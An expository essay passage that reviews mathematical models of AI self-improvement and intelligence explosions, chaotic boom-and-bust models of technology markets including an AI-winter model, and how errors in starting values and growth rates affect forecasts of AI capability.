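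Ord proves this as a general theorem. If $T_n$ is the duration of generation $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ is what it adds, growth is singular exactly when

$$\sum T_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Growth is singular only if capability rises past every level and generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Exceeding one requirement by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. Ord gives the example of a process that multiplies capability $A$ by $2^A$ in every generation, with generation times of $1/n$. It isn't singular, because the sum of $1/n$ is infinite. He compares it with a process that adds only $1/n$ to $A$ in each generation, with generation times of $1/n^{1.01}$. This one is singular, because the generation times have a finite sum and the additions to $A$ don't.

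However, if the first generation of the second process took a year, the process would take about a century to become infinite. By then the other process would have gone through more than $10^{43}$ generations of far larger improvements. So whether growth is singular is a poor guide to which process is ahead at any date a forecaster cares about.

The theorem also distinguishes generation time from doubling time, which is the measure that charts of AI progress usually show. Going from 42 to 1,806 takes 5.4 doublings. If that generation takes a year, its average doubling time is 67 days, down from a year in the first generation, even though both generations take the same time. A doubling time that falls towards zero means growth is faster than exponential, but not necessarily singular. Ord recommends that AI companies report how long their generations take, particularly for pretraining and for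 the later training in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers.

AI companies don't work in neat generations, but Ord gets the same result from a continuous equation with a fixed delay $T$, in which the speed of progress at time $t$ depends on capability at $t - T$. Over any period of length $T$, the speed depends only on levels that $A$ had reached by the start of that period, so it stays finite.

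### Expected phases of an intelligence explosion

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI can already redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. A better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. AI might shorten all of these times considerably, though each probably has some minimum.

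With a minimum generation time and a limit on capability, Ord considers this sequence plausible:

1. Human research produces exponential growth at roughly the historical rate.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off along an S-curve.

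For example, suppose every generation doubles $A$ from a start of 1. The first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. After 22.5 months $A$ is 16, and from then on it doubles every month. $A$ is 32 at month 24, when it would be infinite without the minimum.

The sequence assumes that each generation multiplies $A$ by the same factor. If ideas get harder to find, that factor shrinks and the third phase may never be exponential. The height of the ceiling is also uncertain, because a shortage of training data or the limits of silicon chips might stop growth far below any limit on intelligence. The most useful quantities in the sequence for a forecaster are the shortest possible generation time and the height of the ceiling, but neither has a good estimate. Ord adds that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change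 in the shape of the curve. For example, if AI made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to judge whether an outbreak will grow, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives one for AI development:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The gain $a$ measures how much a small rise in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. Only a fraction $\chi$ of that gain remains after checking, training and deployment. The hardening rate $\sigma$ measures how fast further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if $R$ is above 1, and its effect fades if $R$ is below 1.

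This is the growth law's threshold in another form. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. Without the delay, rewriting his equation in terms of $A$ gives a local returns exponent of $1 + \chi a - \sigma$, which is above 1 exactly when $R$ is above 1. In Jones's model of research, $\lambda$ corresponds to $\chi a$ and $\beta$ corresponds to $\sigma$.

In Burtsev's model, more money or more researchers speed up progress but don't change $R$, because they speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of ideas equally. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that AI research has become self-amplifying. The delay before an improvement leads to better research doesn't change the threshold either, but it limits how fast gains can grow. Even with unlimited research effort, a small gain can grow only by a factor of $R$ per delay. With $R = 2$ and a delay of six months, it can double at most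 once every six months.

Several laboratories can exceed the threshold of 1 together even if none does so alone. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements. Their combined reproduction number is then 1.1 per cycle. If one laboratory were closed off from the other, both would fall back to 0.6.

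Burtsev also simulates a research frontier with a fixed limit. As capability nears that limit, progress gets harder without bound, so $R$ falls towards zero and the self-amplifying period ends. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly broad human-level competence, 50% of the way to the frontier and superintelligence 80% of the way. He set the underlying rate so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback.

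| Gain $a$ | Highest regime reached | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no feedback | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | below threshold | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | slightly above threshold | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | well above threshold | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | far above threshold | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev stresses that these aren't forecasts, since no data determine the rate of hardening, the value of $a$ or where the thresholds lie. But in the model, feedback can matter even below the threshold. With $a$ at 0.5, superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. Stronger feedback also shortens the interval after AGI by a larger proportion than the wait before it.

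### Compute, power and money

The model of Jafari and colleagues lets compute, data, energy and capital grow along with capability. Its total returns exponent adds up capability's direct effect on research and its indirect effects through each of these resources. Even if software feedback alone were too weak, AI research could therefore exceed the threshold because revenue from better AI buys more chips. Jafari and colleagues use the term "critical manifold" for the combinations of technology and policy that make the total exactly 1.

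Physical and financial limits reduce the indirect effects. A data centre can't use more power than its supply delivers, and memory and network links limit how fast it can process data. Rising chip prices and limits on borrowing keep capital from growing faster than exponentially. If resources hit these limits, only the direct effect remains.

Such limits don't rule out a singularity on their own. With a fixed power supply, the proof also requires that capability's direct contribution to its own growth rises no more than in proportion to capability. If better software improved itself more than proportionally on the same chips, the model would still produce a singularity. Jafari and colleagues also claim that their exponent doesn't depend on how one rescales the benchmark results, which is too strong, because the same chess results give an exponent of 0 in ratings and 1 in odds of winning.

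### More copies or better researchers

The formula $L = CA$ treats AI labour as a single quantity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this lets quantity substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do at all and how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

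With a fixed number of people and chips, an explosion requires both efficiency and the automated share of tasks to increase fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do slow down everything else. If only the automated share grows, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks with the same amount of AI labour. Tadepalli calculates a return for each factor, and both returns have to exceed 1.

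The return on efficiency is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For the automated share, he uses METR's time horizons. If the amount of research work falls off as a power law with task length, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better software, because compute is fixed in his model. The return for the automated share is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

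He then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, but he says he doesn't regard this share as the probability of an explosion. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Its central value of 1.07 also implies only a mild explosion, in which each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by about 5%.

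Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing all the other inputs combined would. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The capability estimate is weaker than its high value suggests, because it depends on 96 tasks from METR's suite, which are tidier than real research. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of compute could stop an explosion even if AI did all the thinking.

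### How strong the feedback is now

Tadepalli's returns describe what would happen in the long run if automation continued at its recent pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the present strength of the loop. They call growth a self-sustaining acceleration if AI progress would keep getting faster without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their calibration this requires

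$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The ratio $g_A/g_R$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The elasticity $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

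Cunningham and colleagues set the ratio to 1 because both efficiency and research inputs roughly triple every year, according to estimates. Studies of the ECI put $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at about 6.5, meaning that a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term must exceed $1/6.5$, so each ECI point must make AI research more than about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. This makes the product about 0.6, well short of 1.

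The 9% comes from weak evidence. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a figure of about four times for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also said its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people may misjudge their own productivity. Even an accurate figure for the total benefit of using AI wouldn't show how much one more ECI point adds. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised trial of more and less capable models. They find it clearer that the benefit is rising than how large it is at any point.

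The growth of algorithmic efficiency matters as much here as it does for Tadepalli. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that value and everything else unchanged, the ratio becomes 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per ECI point, below their estimate of 9%. The threshold could also be higher than they calculate if research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the ratio. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Their central numbers best support the finding that present feedback is too weak, but some other reasonable inputs would reverse it.

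A loop with a strength of 0.6 can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose the three values stay constant, training compute is fixed, and human labour and experimental compute keep growing steadily. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows $1/(1-0.585)$, or about 2.4, times as fast as it would if AI didn't help with research. Growth would still be exponential, and it would slow down if the outside inputs stopped growing. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own index rose 1.9 times as fast, mostly because of AI, but this doesn't show that the company has passed the threshold, because a loop below the threshold can produce a speedup that large.

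The loop could also exceed 1 for a while and then fall back below 1. Suppose half of an AI system's compute goes to one process and half to another, and AI researchers can improve only the second. Even if they cut the second's compute to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, because AI is likely to be better at improving parts of the process whose results are easy to check. Progress might also accelerate in the skills that help with AI research without accelerating similarly in the skills that the rest of the economy needs.

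The paper's calibration leaves out slower economic loops, in which revenue from better AI pays for more compute and data. Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A threshold is not chaos

Near a threshold, a small difference in $q$ or $R$ determines whether growth fades or feeds on itself. Ord calls the models "exquisitely sensitive" near these thresholds, where rough measurements of AI can't show which kind of growth to expect. The estimates of Tadepalli and of Cunningham and colleagues are close enough to 1 to make this a practical problem.

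Chaos is a different problem, because it spoils forecasts even when the parameters are known exactly. The growth law isn't chaotic at any value of $q$. Once $q$ and $k$ are known, it gives a smooth path, whether that path slows down or becomes infinite. In Burtsev's model, small gains fade when $R$ is below 1 and grow when it is above 1, and their growth rate changes smoothly across that threshold. Just above it, gains grow very slowly, so the change would at first look like ordinary acceleration rather than erratic movement.

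These growth models also lack the fold that chaos needs, which would send some larger values back to smaller ones. Under the rule $A + A^2$, a larger value always leads to a larger next value. Burtsev's model has a delay, which can cause oscillation in other systems, but its rate of progress is a product of positive factors, so capability never falls.

The slowdown at the end of Ord's sequence could make growth chaotic if it happened in steps. Ord uses the continuous logistic equation to describe how ordinary exponential growth approaches its ceiling. With one step per generation, this equation becomes the discrete logistic map, where chaos would begin at about 3.6-fold growth per generation.

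## Models in which technology booms and busts chaotically

Growth can't be chaotic unless something brings a high level back down. Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, economists had proposed several things that might do this, including pollution, rising wages and overinvestment.

### Pollution in a growth model

The economist Richard Day built one of the earliest such models. Day (1982), in *Irregular growth cycles*, started from the standard theory of economic growth, in which people save part of what they produce and the savings become the capital (machines and buildings) of the next period. He then added pollution. *Delay Differential Neoclassical Growth Model* (2018) describes the effect as a mound-shaped production function: output rises with capital at first, then falls as pollution lowers productivity. A simple version is

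$$k_{t+1} = \frac{sB\,k_t\,(m-k_t)}{1+n}$$

where $k$ is capital per worker, $s$ is the share of output saved, $n$ is the growth of the workforce per period and $B$ sets the level of productivity. At $k = m$, pollution stops production altogether. Dividing $k$ by $m$ turns this into the textbook logistic map with $\mu = sBm/(1+n)$, so chaos begins when $\mu$ is about 3.57.

While capital is scarce, it multiplies by $\mu$ each period. If people save a fifth of output and the workforce is constant, chaos therefore requires each period's output to be about 18 times the capital that produced it. A year's output in a modern economy is normally smaller than its capital stock, so a period would have to last decades. Day's map also assumes that nobody adjusts investment within a period, and it is hard to believe that nobody would do so for decades.

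Day wanted to show that erratic growth was possible. In *The Emergence of Chaos from Classical Economic Growth*, Day (1983) argued that an economy's behaviour can change sharply without an outside cause, and that such a change may be hard to foresee from past experience even when economists understand how the economy works. His earlier paper, *Complex Behavior in System Dynamics Models* (Day, 1981), dealt with models that simulate economies as stocks, flows and feedback loops. He concluded that if such models can be chaotic, policy should aim at the general pattern of behaviour, because predictions of exact levels will fail.

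Later economists put innovation into maps of this kind. Gardini et al. (2008) analyse one by Kiminori Matsuyama that has two regimes, one with no innovation and fast growth and the other with innovation and slower growth.

### Innovations built into equipment

*Long waves and 'evolutionary chaos' in a simple Schumpeterian model* (Silverberg and Lehnert, 1993) presents a model centred on technical change. "Schumpeterian" refers to Joseph Schumpeter, who explained economic growth by new technologies that displace old ones. *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003) describes the mechanism. New technologies arrive at random times, at a constant average rate. Each one exists only in new equipment, so it affects the economy only as firms buy that equipment. Investment in a technology is proportional to its profit rate, so the more profitable technologies take over a growing share of the capital stock. Wages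 respond to the state of the labour market and follow productivity in the long run, but they can run ahead of it or fall behind it for years.

The simulated economy fluctuates over roughly 40 to 60 years without settling into a regular cycle. Silverberg and Lehnert treated its output as if it were historical data and asked whether a standard random process or a nonlinear rule explained it better. Several tests, including Lyapunov exponents, favoured the nonlinear rule. Two to four main variables were enough to describe the behaviour of a much larger system.

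This is weaker evidence for chaos than it seems. The model isn't deterministic, because innovations arrive at random, and those arrivals cause some of its irregularity. The tests also used simulated data, which researchers can make as long as they like, while real records are short. Silverberg notes that finding a 50-year cycle takes 100 to 200 years of annual data, and that nobody had detected chaos in actual growth figures.

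In this model, the wider economy also booms and slumps, even though new technologies arrive at a constant average rate. Silverberg and Lehnert found a similar separation in historical data. Their measure of innovation had almost no correlation with productivity growth in the same year, but it predicted productivity growth 20 to 30 years later well.

### Irregularity at both ends of an S-curve

The usual logistic map is irregular only near its ceiling, because a small starting value grows by nearly the same factor at every step. *Chaoslike states can be expected before and after logistic growth* (Modis and Debecker, 1992) uses a different discrete form of the S-curve that also fluctuates in the early phase. This form connects the false starts before a product takes off, its steep rise and the instability once its market is full. The paper's industrial examples alternate between logistic growth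 and chaotic fluctuations.

The claim is hard to test. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) estimates that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 S-curves. He regards logistic growth as a natural law and expects data to deviate from the curve before and after the growth phase. He can therefore count data that follow the curve as evidence for the law and departures at either end as the expected chaos. Chance alone would produce much the same pattern, particularly early on, when a few large orders can double a new product's sales.

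*Learning the Innovation Journey* examined two biomedical innovations and found that the development teams' actions and results looked chaotic early on but followed an orderly, periodic pattern towards the end. This agrees with Modis and Debecker about the start but not the end, though a development project isn't the same as a market filling up.

The length of the step also needs a reason, as it does in any discrete version of the S-curve. In *Chaos out of Stiff Models*, Saeed and Bach (1992) criticized system dynamics more broadly. They accepted that real systems can be chaotic, but argued that researchers had often forced simple models into chaos with badly specified structures and parameters.

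### Lyapunov exponents from patent counts

Other studies look for chaos in records of technology itself. *以混沌觀點探討產業發展* (Hung, Li and Tu, 2004, on industrial development from the viewpoint of chaos theory) measured an industry's output by its patents at the United States Patent and Trademark Office. The study searched the patent claims for a keyword, month by month, and estimated Lyapunov exponents from the counts. In each industry the exponent was negative at first and later became positive.

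| Industry | Keyword | Years with a positive exponent | Months | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | software | 1992 to 1996 | 60 | 0.17 |
| Semiconductors | semiconductor | 1988 to 1997 | 120 | 0.14 |
| Biotechnology | DNA | 1993 to 1996 | 48 | 0.29 |

If the exponents are per month, a small error in a forecast of biotechnology patents would grow tenfold in about eight months. The researchers took biotechnology's higher exponent as a sign of fiercer competition and shorter life cycles.

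According to Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, a 2011 paper by Shih-Chang Hung and Min-Fen Tu, *Technological change as chaotic process*, found chaotic dynamics in the same three industries. Hung and Tu (2014), in *Is small actually big?*, then studied electronic displays, using patents from 1976 to 2010. They added a second measure, the correlation dimension, which estimates how many variables are needed to describe a process. Describing pure noise takes as many variables as the analyst allows for, while describing a chaotic process may take only a few. They also compared the results with the patents' citation records.

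A positive exponent estimated from a few dozen monthly counts is weak evidence of chaos. The usual method finds two moments when the series looked nearly the same and measures how fast the values that followed them diverged. Random noise also causes divergence. When the expected count is 100 patents a month, the actual count will often be 90 or 110 by chance, and an estimate that doesn't separate this noise from the underlying process can be positive without any chaos.

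A second problem is that plain exponential growth also has a positive exponent, so an industry's exponent could switch from negative to positive simply because its patenting has started to grow quickly. Removing the trend first would help, but the result would then depend on which trend the researchers removed.

Evidence on major innovations points towards chance. Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tested whether the dates of major innovations cluster in time, and found that they cluster more than independent events at a smoothly changing rate would. But Silverberg reports that the clusters had no regular spacing and no sign that one set off the next, so the clustering looked purely random. Patents measure something different, since most cover small improvements, but any claim that innovation follows a chaotic rule has to explain the data better than chance does.

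### Linked technologies that only grow

Roman and Bertolotti apply the idea to AI directly. They build three models in continuous time, beginning with one of how technologies help each other to develop:

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = r y_i\left(1 - \frac{y_i}{u_i}\right), \qquad \frac{du_i}{dt} = \sigma\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k}(y_k - y_i)\Big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the level of technology $i$, which can stand for its performance, its volume of production or the demand for it. The first equation is the continuous logistic equation with growth rate $r$ and ceiling $u_i$, which the paper calls market capacity. The second equation raises that ceiling. It adds up how far the related technologies $k$ are ahead of technology $i$ and multiplies the total by the diffusion rate $\sigma$. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the ceiling never falls.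 (The printed equation has no brackets inside the sum. Summing the gaps is the reading that lets growth stop, as it does in the paper's simulations.)

Roman and Bertolotti model ten technologies linked at random, each with five neighbours. A technology grows until it nears its ceiling, stalls, and starts growing again if its neighbours have moved ahead. They compare this with microprocessors, whose clock speeds levelled off while transistor counts kept rising because manufacturers put more cores on each chip. They expect language models to behave similarly, with shortages of data or computing power interrupting growth until progress in a neighbouring field restarts it. They think the data so far show only the first part of such a curve.

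They were surprised that fast growth with slow diffusion led to earlier stagnation at a lower level. Measuring time in units of $1/r$ shows why, because the equations then depend on $r$ and $\sigma$ only through the ratio $\sigma/r$. A ceiling rises only while a technology is behind its neighbours, so a technology that catches up quickly has little time to gain from them.

For example, suppose two linked technologies both have a ceiling of 100, and one starts at 10 and the other at 1. The second follows the same S-curve about $2.4/r$ time units later. The area between the two curves is 100 times that delay, so the second technology's ceiling rises by roughly $240\,\sigma/r$, if we ignore how the rise changes the curves. With $\sigma$ at 0.001, the rise is about 24 when $r$ is 0.01 and 2.4 when $r$ is 0.1.

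Roman and Bertolotti liken the fast-growth case to private AI companies that guard their findings, and the fast-diffusion case to universities. But the result depends on an assumption that doesn't suit a leading technology, because under it a technology ahead of all its neighbours gets no new room to grow, even from its own progress.

No variable in this model can fall, so the model can't cycle or be chaotic at any values of $r$ and $\sigma$. Each technology starts below its ceiling, the ceiling can't fall, and growth slows to zero before the technology can cross it. This rules out chaos even with ten technologies, when the model has 20 variables, far more than the three that chaos needs in continuous time. This is the model that Roman and Bertolotti compare with trends in computing and language models.

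### A cycle of supply, demand and investment

The business-cycle model describes the market for a single product:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = bz - dx, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = ry\left(1 - \frac{y}{u_0}\right) - \alpha xy, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha xy - cz$$

Supply $x$ grows with investment $z$ at the rate $b$ and decays at the rate $d$. Unmet demand $y$ recovers towards the market capacity $u_0$ and falls when supply meets it. The term $\alpha xy$, the amount of demand being met, also increases investment, because sales attract money. Without further sales, investment decays at the rate $c$. Roman and Bertolotti treat $\alpha$ as the investment rate, although it also appears in the demand equation. They set $b$ to 0.025, $c$ and $d$ to 0.05, $r$ to 0.01 and $u_0$ to 100.

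The equation for demand is the one ecologists use for prey, with supply as the predator. Plentiful demand leads to sales, sales bring in investment, and investment becomes supply only after a delay. By the time supply peaks, it has used up much of the demand. Investment and supply then decline, and demand recovers.

Whether these swings die out depends on $\alpha$. Below 0.001, investment is too weak to sustain any supply, and demand stays at its maximum. From 0.001 to about 0.005, the market settles at a steady state. Above that, the steady state is unstable and the market cycles regularly. At this upper threshold, unmet demand at the steady state is about a fifth of market capacity, and a linear analysis of the equations predicts that the first cycles last about 450 time units.

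So a single product can overshoot repeatedly without outside shocks or chaos. If the parameters stayed fixed, a forecaster could even predict when the next bust would come. Silverberg had objected to an earlier economic model with an equally regular cycle, arguing that econometricians could hardly have missed such a mechanism in the data. This objection applies less to a model of one product, but it is a reason not to expect regular cycles in a whole industry.

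### Ten technologies in one market

In the combined model, each of ten linked technologies has its own supply, demand and investment. The fixed capacity $u_0$ becomes $u_i$, which rises through diffusion as before:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = bz_i - dx_i, \qquad \frac{dz_i}{dt} = \alpha x_i y_i - cz_i$$

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = ry_i\left(1 - \frac{y_i}{u_i}\right) - \alpha x_i y_i, \qquad \frac{du_i}{dt} = \sigma\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k}(y_k - y_i)\Big)$$

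With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the market overshoots once and then settles when $\sigma$ is 0.001, but goes through irregular booms and busts when $\sigma$ is 0.005. That investment rate is only a fifth of the rate at which a single product starts cycling.

The formula for the critical rate helps to explain this, because market capacity is in its denominator. Doubling the capacity halves both thresholds:

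| Market capacity | Supply survives above $\alpha$ = | Cycles begin above $\alpha$ = |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0051 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| 500 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

These values assume a fixed capacity, so they are only a guide when capacity rises slowly. Diffusion raises capacity from its starting value of 100, and once it reaches about 500, an investment rate of 0.001 is enough to make the steady state unstable. When the technologies cycle out of step, some are nearly always behind their neighbours, and each gap raises capacity, which can't fall. In the simulations, capacity levels off in the steady regime but keeps growing in the irregular one, where each boom is generally bigger than the last.

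Roman and Bertolotti repeated the exercise on networks in which a few technologies have most of the links. These hubs amplified local booms, so the irregular behaviour began at lower rates of investment or diffusion. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one particular network.

Their map of the two regimes shows where the market is unstable, but a separate test is needed to tell whether it is chaotic there. For each pair of rates, the map plots the gap between the highest and lowest average demand as a share of the highest. A value near zero means a steady state, and a value near one means large swings, even if those swings form a perfectly regular cycle.

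### Two runs that start 0.01 apart

Roman and Bertolotti did that test at one point on the map, with $\alpha$ at 0.001 and $\sigma$ at 0.005. They ran the combined model twice, with initial demand differing by 0.01, and compared average demand across the ten technologies. The two paths diverged, with an estimated Lyapunov exponent of about 0.001 per unit of model time.

Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of 10 units of demand, a tenth of the initial market capacity. The formula for the prediction horizon gives

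$$T \approx \frac{1}{0.001}\ln\frac{10}{0.01} \approx 6{,}900$$

time units. That is about 15 of the cycles that a single product goes through when its steady state first becomes unstable. Measuring demand a thousand times more accurately would add another 6,900 units.

Roman and Bertolotti say that the paths separate rapidly, but an exponent of 0.001 is small compared with the model's other rates. It is a tenth of the rate at which unmet demand grows and a fiftieth of the rate at which supply and investment decay. An error takes about 690 time units to double, whereas demand doubles in 69 when it is far below capacity and there is little supply to meet it. The model's time units don't correspond to calendar time, but if demand in such a phase doubled every year, an error would take ten years to double, and the forecast would stay within its tolerance for about a century. Chaos this slow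 would hardly affect five-year forecasts.

The exponent may also reflect growth in the booms rather than chaos. Market capacity keeps rising in the irregular regime, so the behaviour isn't bounded, and the distance between two runs can grow simply because the booms do. If the booms grew fivefold over 1,600 time units, that alone would add 0.001 to the exponent. Roman and Bertolotti call their estimate a finite-time one, meaning it covers only the period they simulated. Comparing relative errors, or running the model with capacity that eventually stops rising, would show how much of the exponent comes from folding and how much from growth. Roman and Bertolotti solved the equations in steps of a quarter of a time unit, so coarse time steps probably didn't cause the irregularity.

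They call the chaos transient because demand in the simulations eventually collapses to zero. But the exact equations don't allow a permanent collapse. If demand stayed near zero, investment and supply would shrink until they no longer held demand down, and it would grow again at the rate $r$. The zero in the simulations is therefore either a very long slump or an effect of the computer's limited precision. Applied to AI, the model predicts an eventual recovery, not a permanent collapse.

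### Falling demand and an AI winter

The combined model reuses $y$ from the diffusion model, but $y$ can no longer stand for performance because supply reduces it. Unmet demand falls as customers buy what they want, but selling a product doesn't make it less capable. A bust in this model is a fall in unmet demand, followed by falls in investment and supply. A bust could slow AI progress by leaving less money for research, but none of the equations connects investment to AI capabilities.

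In models of how inventors build on earlier inventions, knowledge usually accumulates. In *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019), technologies are combinations of components, and each technology can become a component of another, so the stock of components only grows. For example, atomic clocks, satellites and receivers combine into GPS, which then becomes part of guided missiles. Technology can be hard to predict even without chaos or busts. Fink and Teimouri expect long-range forecasts to do badly because the technologies developed two years from now will use next year's technologies, which nobody has seen yet.

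The evidence for the boom-and-bust part comes from non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership that people trade online. Roman and Bertolotti compared their simulated demand with a record of 6.1 million NFT transactions from June 2017 to April 2021. Both have sharp collapses and, early on, growing booms. However, they judged the similarity by eye, without fitting the model to the data, and random shocks to a speculative market could produce a similar pattern. NFTs also suit the model better than AI does, because with NFTs the aim is to explain the number of trades itself.

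An AI winter is a period in which AI research loses funding and interest. Roman and Bertolotti argue that a market whose capacity keeps growing can look like a limitless opportunity and so attract too much investment. Each boom then leaves the market more fragile, until disillusionment, new regulation or a technical standstill reduces demand. They see a precedent in the 1980s, when companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) and withdrew once the systems' limits became clear, and an AI winter followed.

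Booms and busts can occur without chaos. Even in its steady regime, the combined model overshoots before it settles, which is a boom and a bust, and a single product with a high investment rate has regular busts. An AI winter would therefore be evidence of overinvestment and delay, but would not show that the market was chaotic.

Roman and Bertolotti acknowledge most of their model's limits. They chose the parameters to illustrate typical behaviour, did not calibrate them to real markets, and gave every technology the same values. They accept that parts of the business-cycle model are debatable and may suit only some industries, and that the model leaves out intellectual causes that also contributed to earlier winters. They conclude that another winter is plausible but not inevitable, and do not predict its date or severity.

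They advise slowing investment, spreading knowledge more widely through open standards and shared research, and having governments fund basic research during downturns. The advice to spread knowledge is in tension with their results, because faster diffusion prolongs growth in the diffusion model but turns a steady market into an erratic one in the combined model. They partly resolve this by recommending links that don't all run through a few dominant companies, since networks without hubs stayed stable at higher rates of diffusion. How much diffusion would be too much for the AI industry depends on parameters that nobody has measured.

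## What small errors in the start, the parameters and the model do to a forecast

Roman and Bertolotti's two runs moved apart, but forecasts that start slightly apart also separate in models without chaos. How serious the separation is depends on whether one measures it in hours of work, as a percentage or in calendar time. An error in the growth rate or in the form of the model often harms the forecast more than an error in the starting value.

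### An error in the starting value

Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of 12 hours and a forecaster estimates it at 13.2, 10% too high. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 768 hours after two years, while the forecast reaches 845. The gap has grown exponentially, from 1.2 hours to 77, but the forecast is still only 10% too high. It also puts every later milestone 17 days too early, whether the milestone is one year away or ten.

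Larger starting errors also shift every forecast date by a fixed amount. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that gives every later date a range of about 15 months.

The shift is constant for every rule of the form $dA/dt = f(A)$, because starting slightly higher amounts to a head start on the same path. If the head start is $\delta t$, the gap at a later level $A$ is about $f(A)\,\delta t$, and the proportional error is that gap divided by $A$. Under the growth law $dA/dt = kA^q$, the proportional error therefore changes by a factor of

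$$\left(\frac{A}{A_0}\right)^{q-1}$$

as capability rises from $A_0$ to $A$. With $q = 0.5$, hundredfold growth shrinks a 1% error to 0.1%. With $q = 1.5$, the same growth raises it to about 10%. On an S-curve the error disappears as $A$ approaches the ceiling.

If growth is hyperbolic, a 1% error in the starting value can make a forecast of the level at a given date badly wrong, yet barely affect a forecast of when a given level will be reached. Suppose the true curve starts at 1 and becomes infinite after ten years, and a forecaster with the same growth equation starts at 1.01. After 9.9 years the true value is 100 and the forecast is 10,100, but the forecast reached 100 only five weeks too early.

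In a chaotic map, the quantity rises and falls through the same levels again and again, while small errors in its starting value grow. In the logistic map at $\mu = 4$, an error doubles on average at each step until it is as large as the whole range. After that, the forecast and the true value are like two unrelated draws from the long-run distribution, with a typical (root-mean-square) difference of 0.5. Beyond this prediction horizon, a single run of the exact rule is therefore a worse forecast than the long-run average, which has a typical error of only 0.35.

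Errors in weather forecasts grow this way. Palmer reports Lorenz's observation that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days. Measuring those systems ten times more accurately would add ten days to a forecast if nothing else went wrong, but in practice it adds less because errors at smaller scales grow faster.

### An error in the growth rate

In exponential growth, an error in the growth rate makes a forecast's proportional error grow over time. METR estimated doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days from the same record, using different starting years. The table applies each doubling time to a 12-hour horizon. A 2,000-hour horizon is about a year of one person's work.

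| Doubling time | Growth in three years | Horizon after three years | Time until a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 48-fold | 580 hours | 4.0 years |
| 131 days | 330-fold | 4,000 hours | 2.6 years |
| 89 days | 5,000-fold | 61,000 hours | 1.8 years |

After three years, the forecasts range from three and a half months of work to 30 years. The forecast times to reach a given milestone differ only by a factor of 2.2, the ratio of the longest doubling time to the shortest. But unlike a starting error, a rate error shifts the forecast date more the further ahead the milestone is.

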